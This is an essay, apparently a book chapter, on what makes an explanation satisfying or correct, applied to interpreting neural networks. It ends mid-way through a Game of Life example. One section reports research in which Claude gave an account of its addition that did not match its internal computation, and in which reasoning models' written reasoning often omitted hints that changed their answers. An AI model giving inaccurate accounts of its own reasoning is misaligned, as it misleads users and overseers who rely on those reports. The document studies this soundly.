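Filling out these sketches requires general principles about training. Simon and colleagues argue that a theory of such principles, which they call *learning mechanics*, is emerging. It would describe how weights change during training, much as classical mechanics describes how objects move. Researchers can already see the network's design, the data, the objective and the rule for changing the weights, so Simon and colleagues think the obstacle is complexity rather than hidden information.

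Some of Simon and colleagues' evidence comes from simplified networks that mathematicians can analyse completely. Other results apply to large models. *Scaling laws* predict a model's error from its size and the amounts of data and computation used to train it. Theorists have also worked out how to adjust training as networks get wider so that the best step size stays nearly the same. Engineers can then find it on a small network, with less computation, and use it on a large one. But predicting the overall error is much easier than predicting particular abilities or biases. Biderman and colleagues also note that a curve fitted to past runs can predict the next one without explaining it. Simon and colleagues expect a theory that covers large language models to take considerable time, and they think it will need a theory of the structure in natural data, which nobody has yet.

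Proponents of learning mechanics hope it will help mechanistic interpretability by explaining why circuits form and testing assumptions that researchers now take for granted, such as that networks represent features along straight directions. That assumption matters for causal abstraction, whose results depend on which alignment maps researchers allow. If a theory of training could show when networks use straight directions, researchers would have a principled reason to allow only linear maps in those cases, although parasite features would remain a problem.

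Simon and colleagues do not expect learning mechanics to replace the study of finished networks, because learning mechanics alone would be too low-level to deal with questions of meaning. The addition network shows why both are needed. Its history explains why it adds angles instead of looking up memorised answers, but not how it gets from 100 and 30 to 17. Explaining that requires the cosines and sines. Nanda and colleagues also had to work out this mechanism before they could trace its history, because they needed to know which five frequencies to look for.

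## What the listener must already accept

The explanation of how a network adds modulo 113 relies on the formula for the cosine of a sum. Readers who remember the formula from school will accept that step, but others may ask why it holds. A teacher could answer with a diagram of two right-angled triangles, and a pupil could then ask why the angles of a triangle add up to 180°. Every answer may be correct, but the questions stop only when an answer reaches something the pupil already accepts.

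The same thing can happen with any explanation:

1. Every explanation cites something, such as a law, a cause, a part or an earlier event.
2. A listener can ask why whatever it cites is so.
3. A finite explanation that does not go round in a circle therefore stops at statements that it does not explain.
4. It satisfies only a listener who grants those statements.

So an explanation can satisfy one listener and not another, even if it is entirely true. This does not make it defective. *Empiricism and Scientific Methodology* (van Fraassen, 1980) points out that Newton used gravity to explain the tides and the motions of the planets, but openly declined to say what causes gravity. He also ignored Kepler's demand that a theory of the heavens explain why there are exactly six planets. If an explanation failed whenever it left something unexplained, then by the third premise nobody could explain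 anything.

### Why magnets repel

The physicist Richard Feynman made a similar argument when an interviewer asked him why two magnets push each other apart. To answer a why-question, he says in the transcript *Richard Feynman on Why Questions*, "you have to be in some framework that you allow something to be true". His example is that Aunt Minnie is in hospital because she slipped on the ice and broke her hip. That would satisfy most people, but not a visitor from another planet who didn't know why people with broken hips go to hospital, or how they get there. A curious human might ask why ice is slippery. Feynman's tentative answer, which has since lost favour, was that a person's weight melts a little of the surface. Someone could then ask why pressure melts ice but not most other solids.

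Feynman could only tell an interviewer with no training in physics that magnetic force is one of the elements of the world. He refused to say that magnets attract as if rubber bands joined them, although the interviewer might well have liked that answer. It would have been false, and also circular, because rubber bands pull back due to electrical forces, which are what the rubber bands were supposed to explain.

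Feynman also noticed that people are not puzzled when a chair pushes back against their hand. That push involves electrical repulsion too, along with the Pauli exclusion principle, a rule of quantum mechanics that limits how closely electrons can crowd together. Magnets seem stranger only because they push from a distance, which is possible because the spins of many electrons in the iron line up and their effects add together. So the things a listener accepts without question are not always more basic than the things that puzzle them. An explanation in terms of a system's smallest parts may end at statements that most listeners find stranger than the behaviour they asked about.

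### Carroll's tortoise

Granting the right statements is not enough. In Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), Achilles presents a short argument about a triangle:

Premise A is that things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and premise B is that the two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing. The conclusion, Z, is that the two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

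The tortoise grants A and B but not Z. Achilles replies that anyone who grants A and B must grant Z, and the tortoise asks him to write that down as a further premise, C: "If A and B are true, Z must be true." The tortoise grants C as well, but still not Z. Achilles then needs a premise D, "If A, B and C are true, Z must be true," and so on without end.

Carroll did not state a moral, but most logicians take the moral to be that a rule of inference is different from a premise. One such rule lets us conclude "Q" from "P" and "if P then Q". Achilles needs the tortoise to *use* this rule, and no number of extra premises will make it do so. A listener's *accepted postulates* must therefore include both statements and rules for getting from some statements to others.

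People disagree about which kinds of argument to accept. Someone who accepts only proofs could grant every fact about a system and still reject a heuristic argument about it, because such an argument assumes independence by default.

In practice, nobody could write out everything a listener accepts, so a list of postulates is always a simplification. Faye (2019), in *The Pragmatic-Rhetorical Theory of Explanation*, borrows an example from the philosopher John Searle. Even "The cat is on the mat" assumes that gravity gives the situation an up and a down. In a weightless spaceship, the cat would be no more on the mat than the mat would be on the cat. Adding gravity to the sentence would still leave out other assumptions, such as that the cat is solid and that something supports the mat.

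### What the question leaves out

So far the question has stayed fixed while the listeners varied. According to van Fraassen, the same words can also ask different questions. He identifies a why-question by three things:

- **The topic** is the fact to be explained.
- **The contrast class** contains the topic and its alternatives, such as Adam's eating the apple and his eating a pear.
- **The relevance relation** determines what sort of reason counts as an answer.

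An answer to "Why does the blood circulate through the body?" could be that the heart pumps it or that it brings oxygen to the tissues. The topic is the same, but one listener wants to know what drives the circulation and the other wants to know what it is for. Van Fraassen also imagines a father who asks his teenage son why the porch light is on. "Because the switch is closed and electricity is reaching the bulb" would normally be a cheeky reply, but it would be a good one if the two were rewiring the house and the father was worried about a short circuit.

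On this theory, someone who answers "Because A" claims that the topic is true, that the alternatives are false, that A is true, and that A stands in the relevance relation to the topic and its contrast class. The word "because" adds nothing more. Whether a why-question arises depends on background knowledge, since people who believe that Peter and Paul both have a disease will not ask why Peter has it rather than Paul.

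Van Fraassen concludes that even an omniscient being would not have a complete explanation of everything. If it had no particular interests, no why-questions would occur to it. It would have all the information needed to answer them, but that information would be an explanation only in relation to a question, just as a person is a neighbour only in relation to someone else. Likewise, the full record of a network's computation is not an explanation until someone asks a question about it.

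He also argued that context can reverse the direction of explanation, and illustrated this with a story. A French nobleman has a 175-foot tower whose shadow spoils his terrace every evening. He tells a guest that he chose the height because Marie Antoinette would have been 175 years old when he built it. A maid tells the guest that the nobleman had killed a servant he loved, and built the tower high enough for its shadow to cover the terrace where he had first declared his love. If the maid is right, the shadow seems to explain the tower's height, although an ordinary flagpole's shadow does not explain the flagpole's height.

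But the shadow did not yet exist when the nobleman chose the height. His earlier wish for such a shadow explains the height. Van Fraassen himself describes the answer as picking out one factor in a network of causes, in this case a person's desire. The story is good evidence that a listener's interests affect which cause to mention, but weak evidence that those interests can turn an effect into a cause.

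### One answer, four listeners

Other philosophers have tried to define mathematically what counts as an explanation for a given listener. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard, 2025) discusses two of these definitions and adapts an example from the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors. Alice comes back from a trip with a tan. Her friend Bob asks why she is so tanned, and she says, "I was just in Rome!"

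In Gärdenfors's theory, from 1980, we have to go back to what the listener believed before learning the fact. Information explains the fact if it would have made the fact less surprising then. Suppose that Alice gets a tan if she visits a tanning salon, or if she is in Rome and it is sunny there. Before seeing her, Bob thinks there is a 10% chance that she has been in Rome, an 80% chance that it was sunny there, and a 5% chance that she has been to a salon, all independent of each other. The chance of a tan is then

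1 − (1 − 0.1 × 0.8) × (1 − 0.05) = 0.126

If we add that she was in Rome, the probability that she was there rises from 0.1 to 1, and the chance of a tan rises to 0.81. Her answer makes the tan much less surprising, so it explains the tan to Bob.

Faye objects that people who ask why their dahlias have wilted are already certain that they have, so hearing about a frost cannot make them more confident of it. Gärdenfors avoids this problem by using the listener's beliefs from before they learned of the wilting. A more serious objection is that an answer can reduce surprise without citing a cause. For example, hearing that John Jones takes birth-control pills might make it less surprising that he is not pregnant, although the pills are not the reason.

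Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl brought causes into the definition in 2005. They describe a listener's state as the set of situations that the listener considers possible. In the slightly simplified form that Harding and colleagues give, a statement explains a fact to a listener if it meets four conditions:

- The fact holds in every situation the listener considers possible.
- In every one of those situations where the statement is true, what it describes is an actual cause of the fact, meaning roughly that it contributed to bringing the fact about.
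- No part of the statement would be enough by itself.
- The statement is false in at least one of the situations, so the listener did not already know it.

We can now give Alice's answer to four listeners who differ in what else they know:

| What the listener already knows | Chance of a tan before and after the answer | Halpern and Pearl's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the trip | 12.6% → 81% | Partial explanation |
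| It was sunny in Rome | 14.5% → 100% | Explanation |
| It rained in Rome all week | 5% → 5% | No explanation |
| Alice was in Rome | 81% → 81% | No explanation |

The answer explains the tan to a listener who knows it was sunny, but not to one who knows it rained. A listener who already knows about the trip needs a different answer, such as "It was sunny." That would raise the chance of a tan from 81% to 100% and would also meet Halpern and Pearl's conditions.

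The two definitions disagree about the listener who knows nothing about the trip. For all that listener knows, Alice was in Rome in the rain and got her tan at a salon. In that case, Rome would not be a cause of the tan, so the answer fails the second condition. Halpern and Pearl would want Alice to say that she was in Rome and that it was sunny.

This seems too strict. Most people would accept Alice's answer and infer that it was sunny, since otherwise she would not have given Rome as the reason. Harding and colleagues argue that the second condition is backwards, because people often ask for an explanation when they do not know what causes what.

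They also reject the condition that the listener must not already know the statement. Suppose a house burns down, and Bob knows that it had a thatched roof and that there had been no rain, but not whether either causes fires. The answer "Because it had a thatched roof" repeats a fact he knew, but he learns from it which fact mattered.

### Proofs and persons

Hempel accepted that an explanation may enlighten one person and not another, but he did not think this affected whether it was a good explanation. In a passage that Faye quotes, he proposes a concept of explanation that is no more relative to "questioning individuals" than "the concept of mathematical proof" is. A proof of Pythagoras' theorem is still a proof even if a student fails to follow it. Similarly, for Hempel, a derivation from true laws and conditions would be an explanation even if nobody found it helpful.

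Hempel's comparison with proof is good, but it supports less than he wanted. A proof depends on axioms and rules, though not on persons. The usual proofs of Pythagoras' theorem need Euclid's assumption about parallel lines, and the theorem is false on the surface of a sphere, where that assumption fails. Whether a conclusion follows from given postulates is the same for everyone, but listeners may differ in whether they accept those postulates, and the regress argument needs only that difference.

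Faye replies that the formal view cannot even identify the question, because it leaves out the contrast the questioner has in mind. Hempel could answer by including the contrast in the statement of what is to be explained. He would then have to say what makes a reason relevant. Van Fraassen, who gives context the largest role, has the most difficulty doing so.

In 1987, Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon argued against van Fraassen that any true statement can explain any other unless something limits which relevance relations are allowed. Suppose someone asks why President Kennedy died on 22 November 1963 rather than on some other date, and the relevance relation is the influence of the stars. A true description of the sky at Kennedy's birth then counts as an answer. The same problem arises without astrology, because we can invent a relation that connects any two true statements.

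Van Fraassen had partly anticipated this. He lets even a witch's spell count as relevant at first, because he evaluates answers later, by how likely they are to be true, how far they favour the topic over its alternatives, and whether a better answer makes them irrelevant. But to judge whether an answer favours the topic, we have to set aside some of what we know, including the topic itself, and he admits that neither he nor anyone else can say much about how to choose what remains. Elsewhere he says that a factor must be scientifically relevant before context can select it. That would exclude the stars, but it also concedes that context alone does not settle relevance.

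### Causes from the world, choices from the listener

Harding and colleagues offer a way for a theory of explanation to take account of the listener without accepting explanations that appeal to the stars. They assume that "The fact holds because of X" is true only if X was an actual cause of the fact, whatever the listener believes. Since most facts have many causes, the listener's knowledge and aims then determine which true answer is best.

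Harding and colleagues apply this to an example that van Fraassen took from the philosopher N. R. Hanson. After a fatal road accident, a physician attributes the death to multiple haemorrhage, a barrister to the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder to faulty brake blocks, and a town planner to tall shrubbery at the bend. Van Fraassen holds that different contexts make different kinds of factor relevant. Harding and colleagues think all four people cite parts of the same causal story to audiences who have different decisions to make. If a physician had witnessed the accident and was testifying about whether the driver was distracted, it would be unhelpful for her to talk about internal injuries.

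They measure how good an answer is by how much it improves the listener's decisions. Suppose Bob arrives late to meet Charlie, who is cross with him. Bob also forgot Charlie's birthday last week. He knows that his lateness is one cause of Charlie's mood and thinks there is a 50% chance that the birthday is another. He will apologise for being late and has to decide whether to mention the birthday too. The right apology scores 1 and the wrong one scores −1. He asks their friend Alice why Charlie is cross. She has time to mention only one cause and says, "Because you were late."

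Bob learns nothing from the literal meaning of this explanation, and if he chooses at random, his average score is 0. But if the birthday had mattered, Alice would have mentioned it, because Bob would then have known exactly what to do. Since she did not, he can infer that Charlie is cross only about the lateness. He makes the right apology and scores 1, so the value of the explanation is 1 − 0 = 1. Alice cited a cause he already knew, and her explanation helped him because he knew what else she could have said.

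This gives a convincing answer to Kitcher and Salmon, since the stars at Kennedy's birth did not cause the date of his death and no choice of listener can change that. However, the account relies on a separate theory of actual causation, and because it deals mainly with causal explanations, it does not obviously cover the bridges of Königsberg. It also assumes that the speaker wants to help. If Alice were trying to protect Charlie or herself, Bob could not safely conclude anything from what she left out.

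### Who is asking about the network?

The same division between fixed facts and listeners' choices appears in interpretability research. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that an explanation of a neural network is faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's own. This match does not depend on who is listening. But they argue that the *best* explanation depends on who will use it.

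Whether an explanation is satisfactory depends partly on the person's purpose. Someone who wants to nudge a model's behaviour may need only a rough account, while someone who has to guarantee the safety of a critical system needs a precise one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob as saying that there is "only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision". An explanation at maximum precision would reproduce the noise in the weights as well as their structure. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that people must choose how to measure precision, as the disputed score of 87% for the GPT-2 circuit illustrates.

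The other is the set of concepts and assumptions that the person starts with. For example, researchers often use a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool trained to rewrite a network's activations as combinations of features. Using it requires assuming that only a few features are active at a time and that the network represents them along straight directions. Some versions also require assuming that a feature with a small activation is rarely important. The results can still seem free of human theory, because researchers don't specify which features to look for. A researcher who doubts these assumptions can accept every number the tool produces and still reject the explanation, much as the tortoise accepts A and B but not the conclusion.

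More explanation can usually close such a gap. A reader who does not know the formula for the cosine of a sum can learn it from more familiar facts about triangles. Ayonrinde and Jaburi worry that this may not always work, because a network could rely on what they call *alien concepts*, which no amount of teaching could translate into human terms. An explanation that used such a concept could be faithful and still never reach a statement that any person understands and accepts.

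Their *principle of explanatory optimism* is the conjecture that, given enough time and good tools, people could understand everything important about how such a system behaves, or, in its weaker form, most of it. They think mechanistic interpretability needs at least the weaker form to be true, but they offer no argument for either.

### What the law requires

A European court has had to decide which listener an explanation must satisfy. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her a poor risk in an automated assessment. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people in this position to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted that phrase in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025.

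The Court held that the agency must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it *actually* applied to her data. A complicated formula would not be enough, nor would a detailed description of every step. A complete printout of a neural network's calculations would therefore fall short, however correct it is. The word "actually" also rules out a simple story that does not match what the system did.

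The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the woman how far different personal data would have led to a different result. This is close to Woodward's view of explanation, and it suits a listener who has to decide whether to contest a decision. The ruling also deals with companies that would rather not explain. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

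Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part that certain high-risk AI systems played in a decision, and of the decision's main elements. It covers decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and the organisation that used the system must provide the explanation. The article was due to apply from 2 August 2026. But the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, in effect since that July, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. For the kinds of system that Article 86 covers, those duties now apply from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act, so its own date may not have changed. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and it is doubtful how far anyone can rely on it before the rules for those systems apply. Until then,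 the right in the GDPR is safer to use.

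## When a satisfying explanation is wrong

The Court of Justice required the credit agency's explanation to be intelligible and to describe the procedure that the agency actually applied. An explanation can meet either requirement without the other. A listener *accepts* an explanation if they grant its premises and the step from them to the explanandum. The explanation is *correct* if its premises are true and are related to the explanandum in the stated way, for instance as its cause or as the parts that produce it. John Jones may take birth-control pills, but they are not why he isn't pregnant, so an explanation with true premises can still be incorrect.

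People accept and reject both correct and incorrect explanations. Most people correctly accept that the moon's gravity is the main cause of the tides. For about a century, many people also accepted that ice is slippery because a person's weight melts the surface. But one atmosphere of extra pressure lowers the melting point of ice by only about 0.0074°C. A 70-kilogram person standing on one shoe with a 200-square-centimetre sole adds about a third of an atmosphere, which lowers the melting point by less than 0.003°C. This is too little to explain why people slip on much colder ice.

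A correct explanation can also be widely rejected. In 1912 Alfred Wegener proposed that South America and Africa have matching fossils because the continents were once joined. Most geologists rejected this for some fifty years, partly because Wegener had no good account of what could move a continent. An explanation can also lose acceptance over time. Kepler thought there were six planets because there are five regular solids, one for each gap between neighbouring orbits. No astronomer accepts this today, but it was already wrong when Kepler believed it.

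### Irrelevant details about smaller parts

If people prefer explanations that mention smaller parts, they may accept an account of a system's components even when it doesn't explain anything. Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor (2016) tested for this preference in *Examining the Specificity of the Seductive Allure Effect*. They took 24 findings from six sciences, ranging from physics to social science, and wrote four explanations of each.

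One finding was that male anole lizards bob their heads faster when they see another male. The good explanation was that the lizards bob their heads as a threat to defend their territory. The bad one was that males are looking for mates and head-bobbing is common in the mating season, which does not explain why they bob faster when they see another male. The other two versions repeated these explanations and added that aggression is associated with high testosterone. Experts confirmed that such additions explained nothing further. The four versions were almost the same length.

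The 259 participants were online workers and psychology students. Each rated twelve explanations from −3 (very poor) to 3 (very good), and about half of them saw only versions with the added details. These versions averaged 1.26, compared with 1.04 for those without the details. The quality of the explanation made over five times as much difference, with good explanations averaging 1.76 and bad ones 0.53. So the participants could tell good explanations from bad, but on average they still rated the bad ones above the midpoint of the scale.

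Among the online workers, the details raised the average rating for bad explanations from 0.52 to 0.99, but for good ones only from 1.71 to 1.80. The students showed no clear difference of this kind. In social science, adding details from psychology lowered the ratings.

Later attempts to repeat the result have failed. Wilson, Lonergan and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?*, ran three preregistered online experiments with similar and sometimes identical materials and could not reproduce the effect. FORRT's database of replications records another failure in its entry *The seductive allure is a reductive allure*. In that replication, participants did not clearly rate even the good explanations above the bad ones, so the study may not have been sensitive enough to detect a small effect.

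It is therefore doubtful that people generally prefer explanations that mention smaller parts. There is better support for the narrower finding that started this research, that irrelevant neuroscience makes explanations in psychology more appealing. Hopkins and colleagues cite several replications. Other irrelevant features can also make explanations more appealing. According to *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena*, people prefer longer explanations and those that add an empty label for the phenomenon, as when the doctor in Molière's play says that opium puts people to sleep because of its "dormitive virtue".

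### Confidence before and after explaining

People also misjudge how well they understand things before anyone gives them an explanation. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed this in 2002 in a series of experiments, the first of them with sixteen graduate students at Yale. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the procedure:

1. Participants learn to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
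2. They rate how well they understand the workings of 48 things, such as a zip or a can opener.
3. They write a step-by-step causal explanation of four of them.
4. They answer a question that requires knowing how the thing works, and then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rate their understanding again.

Participants rated their understanding of how things work higher before they tried to explain them than afterwards. Rozenblit and Keil called this overestimate the *illusion of explanatory depth*. It was larger for mechanisms than for facts such as capital cities, for the plots of films, or for procedures such as cooking pasta, which suggests that it wasn't only ordinary overconfidence or a tendency to become more modest after any test. People usually notice at once when they can't name a capital, but they can use a zip for decades without finding out that they don't know how it works.

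*Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may feel they know things they could easily look up or get from an AI, and that they may mistake a shallow answer for a deep one if they trust its source. If so, a chatbot that explains itself fluently could make users more confident without improving their understanding.

### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

Interpretability researchers can be misled in similar ways, but they can check for this by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers and seeing whether their method still produces a convincing explanation. Such a check is rarely available for other systems.

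The classic example is the *saliency map*, which highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered most when a network classified a picture. The simplest kind shows how much a slight change to each pixel would change the score for a label such as "dog". Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested several kinds in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They randomised the layers of a trained image classifier one after another, starting at the output, which soon made its classifications worthless. The simplest maps changed a lot, but those from a popular method called guided backpropagation hardly changed and still showed a crisp outline of the object. An edge detector, which uses no network, produced similar pictures.

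Guided backpropagation works backwards through the network and throws away negative values at each layer. Weili Nie and colleagues showed the same year that this partly reconstructs the original picture. The maps looked convincing because people could recognise the dog in them, but that was no evidence of how the network had recognised it. Gal Yona and Daniel Greenfeld later argued that some of the failures were due to the choice of task. If a picture contains only one conspicuous object, maps for two very different networks may both highlight it.

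Thomas Heap and colleagues reported a similar problem with sparse autoencoders in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025). Researchers often use a language model to label the features that these tools find. The model reads texts in which a feature is active and proposes a label, such as "words for bridges". To score the label, a model then uses it to guess which other texts activate the feature.

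Heap and colleagues did this for language models from the Pythia family and for copies of them with random weights. In many settings, the labels scored about as well for the random copies as for the trained models. The labels for the random copies could still be accurate, because a random network turns different words into different activations, so some of its features may really respond to words for bridges. But it has not learned anything about bridges, so a good score does not show that a network learned a feature in training. The random networks' features also tended to be simpler, often responding to a single token, and the researchers recommend measuring how abstract a feature is as well as how well its label scores.

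### How Claude adds 36 and 59

A language model can also produce explanations of its own behaviour. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got this answer, it said it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens.

The researchers also traced the computation inside the model, using a method with limitations of its own, and found no carrying. One group of features estimated the sum at roughly 92. Another computed only its last digit, 5, from the last digits 6 and 9. Together these give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. The last-digit features were also active in quite different texts that required adding numbers with the same last digits, such as journal references in which the year depends on the volume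 number.

Claude's reply is a good justification of the answer 95, and a teacher would accept it, but it appears to be wrong about how Claude got the answer. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition from explanations that people had written, but had to develop its own internal method for adding. Ordinary training on text would not force the explanation to match the method.

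Other experiments have tested models' accounts of themselves in cases where researchers knew in advance what an accurate account should include. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours option A. If the hint made a model switch to the suggested option, an accurate account of its reasoning would have to mention the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned it in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%.

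In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey added the activations for a concept to a model during a conversation and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 reported something unusual and named the concept about 20% of the time. It almost never reported anything when Lindsey had added nothing, so the successes were probably not lucky guesses.

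Training may improve models' explanations of themselves. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), Belinda Li and colleagues trained models to predict, for example, which words in a question had influenced their answers. Each model generally explained itself better than other models could explain it, even when the other models were more capable. But the researchers used existing interpretability methods to decide which explanations were right, so a trained model could also learn those methods' mistakes.

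### Two kinds of faithfulness

Ayonrinde and Jaburi say an explanation of a network has *behavioural faithfulness* if it predicts the network's outputs, and *explanatory faithfulness* if its intermediate steps also match the network's. To make this match precise, they treat the explanation as an algorithm that gives values for the activations at each layer, and compare these values with the network's real activations over a stated range of inputs.

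A tiny network that outputs the larger of two numbers, x and y, shows the difference. It has one neuron, n:

n = max(0, y − x)
output = x + n

If x is 3 and y is 8, the neuron's activation is 5 and the output is 3 + 5 = 8. Suppose that one researcher has described the network correctly, a second thinks that it starts from y and adds whatever x has in excess, and a third thinks that it just copies y:

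| Explanation | Output for (3, 8) | Output for (9, 4) | Neuron for (3, 8) | Output for (3, 8) if we set the neuron to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x + max(0, y − x) (correct) | 8 | 9 | 5 | 3 |
| y + max(0, x − y) | 8 | 9 | 0 | 8 |
| y | 8 | 4 | – | 8 |

The third explanation works only if y is at least as large as x, so trying (9, 4) refutes it. The second gives the right output for every pair of numbers, so it has perfect behavioural faithfulness and ordinary testing would not expose it. But it gets the neuron's activation wrong, and it wrongly predicts that setting the neuron to 0 will make no difference.

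Explaining 36 + 59 by carrying has the same fault as the second researcher's explanation. It predicts the right answer, and we might not be able to distinguish it from the traced computation even by looking at typical mistakes. Someone who forgets to carry the 1 gets 85, but so does someone who estimates the sum at 88 and picks the nearest number ending in 5.

An explanation that matches every step exactly must also get the outputs right, since the output is the last step. An approximate match can still get them wrong. In the network that adds modulo 113, for example, a small error at frequency 14 is enough to turn 17 into 25.

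The steps of a real network are also harder to check than those of the toy, because an explanation usually refers to variables such as "the sum so far", and researchers have to decide which activations those correspond to. Ayonrinde and Jaburi believe that each network contains a single idealised explanation, which they call its *ur-explanation*, and that this gives researchers something definite to be right or wrong about. But Méloux and colleagues found 45,702 explanations of one small network, so even if an ur-explanation exists, it may be hard to identify.

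### Tests that do not depend on appeal

Researchers can check an explanation without asking whether anybody likes it. The usual tests support different conclusions:

| Test | What passing it shows | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting outputs for new inputs | The explanation captures a pattern that goes beyond the examples it was based on | The network may produce the pattern by different steps |
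| Predicting the result of an intervention | Changing that part of the network has the effect the explanation says it should | Another explanation may predict the same effect, or the network may behave differently in its normal states |
| Comparing the result with that for a randomised network | The result depends on what the network has learned | The explanation may misdescribe what the network has learned |

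Researchers should make their predictions before seeing the results. *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding* (Heck, 2026) recommends that scientists use preregistration and formal models to expose gaps in what they think they understand. Researchers must also choose new inputs for which rival explanations lead to different predictions. Someone who tested the toy network on a thousand pairs in which y was larger, such as (3, 8) and (2, 6), would never find out that it does not simply copy y.

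For interventions, Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt the philosopher Jacqueline Harding's three criteria for when activations represent a property, such as whether the subject of a sentence is plural. The activations must carry information about the property. The model must use that information, so that removing it makes the model worse at its task. It must be possible to make the activations misrepresent the property, for instance by swapping in activations from another sentence so that the model treats a singular subject as plural.

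An explanation can pass one of these checks and fail another. Sutter and colleagues found a supposed "carry the one" variable in Llama 3.1. It passed when they swapped its values between sums, but apparently failed when they deleted it.

A high score is weaker evidence that a tool has found what a network learned if the tool scores almost as well on a random network. If labels predict a feature's activity 80% of the time in a trained network and 78% of the time in a random one, most of the score has nothing to do with learning. A random network is the right comparison for claims about what training added. To test whether two particular coordinates represent the carry, it is more useful to compare them with two random coordinates from the same trained network, as Sutter and colleagues did.

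## From the parts to the behaviour

Researchers can run these tests on a neural network because they can read and change all its components. That access would be enough to explain the network only if the components determined its behaviour, someone could derive the behaviour from them, and the derivation explained it. Components can determine behaviour that no one can derive from them, and a derivation can be correct without explaining the behaviour.

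### What the parts fix

A system's behaviour *supervenes* on its components when the components determine the behaviour. Even then, different components can produce the same behaviour, as when two calculators with quite different chips give the same answers.

Some facts about a thing depend on more than its parts. A banknote could match a real one atom for atom and still be a forgery, because a genuine note has to come from the central bank. Similarly, a language model's weights and input determine how it answers "Who is the president of France?", but not whether the answer is true, which depends on the date.

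Randomness is a less serious exception. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, points out that the software around a language model usually picks tokens partly at random, and that hardware can introduce small variations in rounding. So the same question can get different answers. But the random numbers and the rounding are also facts about the system, and if we include them, its behaviour still supervenes on its components and conditions.

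Tiny differences in the parts may also have large effects. Havlík cites a 2021 experiment in which changing a single starting weight by about 0.0000000001 could affect training as much as replacing all the starting weights with new random ones. Supervenience guarantees that any difference in behaviour comes from some difference in the components or conditions, but we can't tell from that alone which differences matter.

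### Temperature and moving molecules

To derive the behaviour, we need to get from statements about the parts to statements about the whole. In *The Structure of Science*, Nagel uses the example of a gas to explain what this requires. Physicists found by experiment that the pressure p, volume V and absolute temperature T of a thin gas obey the law pV = kT, where k is a constant for a given quantity of gas. They later derived this law from the mechanics of molecules.

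Suppose a molecule of mass m bounces back and forth across a cubical box of side L at speed v. It hits the far wall once every 2L ÷ v seconds and delivers a momentum of 2mv each time, so its average force on the wall is mv² ÷ L. The wall's area is L², so the pressure is mv² ÷ V. If N molecules move in random directions, on average a third of v² belongs to motion towards or away from any one wall. This gives

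pV = Nmv² ÷ 3 = 2E ÷ 3

where v² is now an average and E is the total kinetic energy of the molecules, N × ½mv².

This looks very like the gas law, but mechanics alone does not lead from one to the other, because the word "temperature" does not occur in it. Apart from some trivial exceptions, a valid deduction cannot have a term in its conclusion that is missing from its premises. Nagel therefore requires two things of a reduction:

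- **Connectability.** Where the laws to be derived contain a term that the more basic theory lacks, some postulate must connect that term with the theory's own terms. Here the postulate is 2E ÷ 3 = kT.
- **Derivability.** With the help of such postulates, the laws must follow from the more basic theory. Here, replacing 2E ÷ 3 with kT gives pV = kT.

If we heat a sealed container of gas from 300 to 330 kelvin, the molecules' kinetic energy and the pressure both rise by 10%.

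Nagel thinks the connecting postulate may be either a convention or a factual hypothesis, depending on how one sets out the theory. It is a hypothesis if we can calculate the molecules' energy from something other than temperature, such as how the gas flows, and then check whether it is proportional to the temperature. He denies that the postulate states what "temperature" already means, because people who say that their milk is at 10°C are not talking about molecules, and many have never heard of them. We could redefine the word to mean molecular energy, but then we would need a further claim to link the new meaning with what thermometers measure.

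Nagel also requires that the premises have independent support, since otherwise anyone could "reduce" a science by choosing premises that entail its laws. Few physicists would have been impressed if the kinetic theory had yielded only this one gas law, which they already knew. But the theory also connected many other laws and led to corrections for gases that the simple law does not fit.

The same conditions apply to neural networks. A list of weights and activations does not contain the phrase "the sum of x and y", so a researcher who claims that a network computes this sum needs an alignment map to connect the phrase with particular activations. Independent support matters because Sutter and colleagues' proof about unrestricted maps shows that almost any algorithm fits if the map is flexible enough.

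### Deriving a glider

In the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway published in 1970, we can carry out the whole derivation by hand. It takes place on an endless grid of squares, or cells, each either live or dead. Every cell has eight neighbours, counting diagonals. At each step, all the cells change at once by this rule:

- A live cell stays live if it has two or three live neighbours, and otherwise dies.
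- A dead cell becomes live if it has exactly three live neighbours, and otherwise stays dead.

Here are four steps from a pattern of five live cells:

```
start      step 1     step 2     step 3     step 4
· ■ · ·    · · · ·    · · · ·    · · · ·    · · · ·
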